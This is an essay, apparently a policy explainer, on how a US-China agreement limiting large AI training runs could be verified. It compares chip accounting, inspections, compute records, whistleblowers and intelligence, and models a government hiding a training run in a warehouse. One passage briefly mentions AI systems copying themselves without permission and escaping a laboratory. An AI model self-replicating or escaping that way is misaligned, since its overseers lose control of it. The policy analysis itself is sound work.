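*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban large-scale AI training. According to the paper, the ban could be enforced either by ensuring that nobody has the necessary chips or by monitoring how people use them. The treaty would use the second approach, with continuous monitoring at declared data centres.

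*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computing is what the country claims it is, and that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing. The main methods differ in what they can detect and what information they expose.

| Method | What it can find | What it reveals | Is it ready? |
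|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Partly |
| Data-centre inspection | Extra chips or forbidden connections at known sites | Equipment and security arrangements | Simple visits are, but close monitoring is not |
| Records of computing work | Forbidden training among permitted work | Ideally, only whether the declaration is true | No |
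| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the informant knows | Yes, but results are uncertain |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and hiring | Whatever the spies find, with no agreed limit | Yes, but results are uncertain |

**Chip accounting** starts at the factory. Each company that handles a chip records where it goes, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes cameras in chip factories, stock checks and interviews with employees. Much of the information is already public. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

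Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the two governments would have to agree to inspections of factories on an island that Beijing claims. An honest Chinese list of its chips would also include smuggled ones and show Washington where its export controls are failing. Beijing would be unlikely to provide that list unless Washington promised not to use it to tighten the controls.

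Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and examine how they are connected. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions usually requires less. The draft treaty would therefore allow limits on the speed of the connections, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. This distinction is becoming less clear because developers now do much of a model's later training by having it produce answers and grading them, which is mostly the same kind of work as serving users.

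Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors may learn about the equipment in a data centre and its vulnerabilities. The draft treaty would therefore use more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at sensitive sites. But this approach depends on monitoring devices that both sides trust, and those do not exist yet.

Inspectors could use **records of computing work** to check how a country uses its chips without seeing its models. A developer would save copies of the model during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors would choose parts of the training at random, and a small computing cluster that both sides trust would repeat them. If the results matched the saved copies, that would confirm the developer's account of those parts.

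If training has 10,000 parts and the developer has lied about 5% of them, repeating 60 parts chosen at random would catch at least one lie about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This would take 0.6% of the original computing. Power meters could show whether the chips had done other work. If a data centre used enough electricity for 100 days of full operation but its operator declared only 80, the operator would have to explain the difference.

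Baker and colleagues also consider devices that would read the traffic between chips, and features inside the chips that would record their work. Features inside chips could be the most accurate, but each side would have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained backdoors, which the company denied. Beijing is unlikely to rely on the same company's chips to check whether China is cheating. Devices outside the chips could suit both sides better, but engineers have not yet built and tested much of this technology, and until they do, a determined state could probably get around it.

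**Whistleblowing** requires no new technology. A secret training run needs engineers, electricians and people to buy equipment, and any of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for such reports. Baker and colleagues add formal interviews with staff, but note that both methods depend on how loyal the participants are and how well they lie. Both would also work better in the US, the more open country, where an engineer can call a journalist. A Chinese engineer who contacted foreign inspectors might go to prison for spying. US officials would therefore worry that they were revealing more about American projects than they were learning about Chinese ones.

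**Intelligence agencies** can look for chip rentals, unusual hiring and large payments without anyone's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project and see who accepts. But it predicts that secret AI research would be harder to find than a secret weapons programme, because AI research leaves little physical trace apart from chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. Agencies may also be reluctant to share their evidence, since it could reveal their sources.

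### A hidden training run

Suppose the two countries ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, and one government decides to cheat. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The government would reach the limit in about 29 days with 100,000 of these chips, or about 289 days with 10,000.

A site with 100,000 chips would use around 140 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster of this size could technically run under the sea, but repairs would be extremely difficult. Mines would be easier places to hide a cluster, and ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still, because deliveries and staff there attract little attention.

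The government chooses to put 10,000 chips in a warehouse. They use about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes, so their electricity use could plausibly pass for a factory's. Counting chips would not help much, because these are 1% of the roughly one million missing chips. Anyone inspecting declared data centres or checking their records would find nothing wrong.

The remaining ways to detect the project are whistleblowers and foreign intelligence. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that someone on the staff reports it and a 3% chance that a foreign agency finds it. If equipping the warehouse takes six months and training takes another nine and a half, the chance of discovery is about 54%. A site with 100,000 chips might take a year to build and face a 15% chance of discovery each month. Its training would take only a month, but its total chance of discovery would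 be about 88%, so the slower warehouse project would be less likely to be caught.

In the earlier example of a promise not to build a powerful system, cheating gained 50 and cooperation was worth 90, so the chance of discovery had to be about 56% to deter cheating. The chance of discovering the warehouse is just below that, so the government might try it. If rewards for whistleblowers doubled the chance of a report to 4% a month, the total chance of discovery would rise to about 67%, which would be enough to deter cheating. These monthly figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But because the other methods miss the warehouse altogether, small changes in how willing staff are to talk make a large difference to the chance of discovery.

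Inspectors also have to find the warehouse before training ends. An inspector who arrives in the warehouse's third month can demand that the chips stop, but one who arrives after training will find only hardware, because someone can copy the finished model onto a few disks and take it away.

The limit would also weaken every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after 16 months the warehouse could train an equally capable model in about 72 days and stay well below the limit. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

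### If checking were perfect

We can more easily see what is blocking each proposal by imagining a device that proves whether a country is complying and reveals nothing else. If a government would still refuse the proposal, the obstacle is a lack of political will.

With such a device, Trump could no longer object that a joint slowdown would let China catch up, but Beijing would still have to accept staying behind. The lack of verification is therefore a serious obstacle for Washington, though a lack of will is probably the bigger one for Beijing. The device might not persuade Trump, since he also has to think about American companies that want to keep growing.

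The lack of verification weakens some red lines more than others. Neither government has an obvious interest in AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and both would probably agree to forbid them. But a laboratory could break the rule, perhaps by accident, and outsiders would find out only if a system escaped. The Trump administration dislikes global rules, but that does not necessarily rule out a promise between two countries.

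A rule that developers must test models before releasing them would be easier to check than a limit on training, because others can examine a released model. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and the American testing centre CAISI published its own evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. If a company claimed that its model refused to help make a biological weapon, testers in the other country could check, but they could not tell what tests the company had run before release or what it did with models it never released. For public models, the main obstacle is a lack of political will, at least in the US government, which has been reluctant to impose such duties on American companies.

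The two governments already have the technology to exchange test categories or lessons from incidents. Such an exchange needs hardly any verification, because each side can judge for itself whether the advice is useful.

Sabotage does not need the other side's consent, but a state cannot sabotage a warehouse it hasn't found. Sabotage therefore also fails for lack of verification, and a mistake would be worse than under a treaty because the state would act on it by attacking.

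Political will can change much faster than technology. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 quickly led to international cooperation, and think an AI disaster could do the same. But after the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree how to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years. If an AI disaster made Trump and Xi want a limit on training next month, they would probably have to make a similar compromise, covering the largest data centres but not the warehouses.
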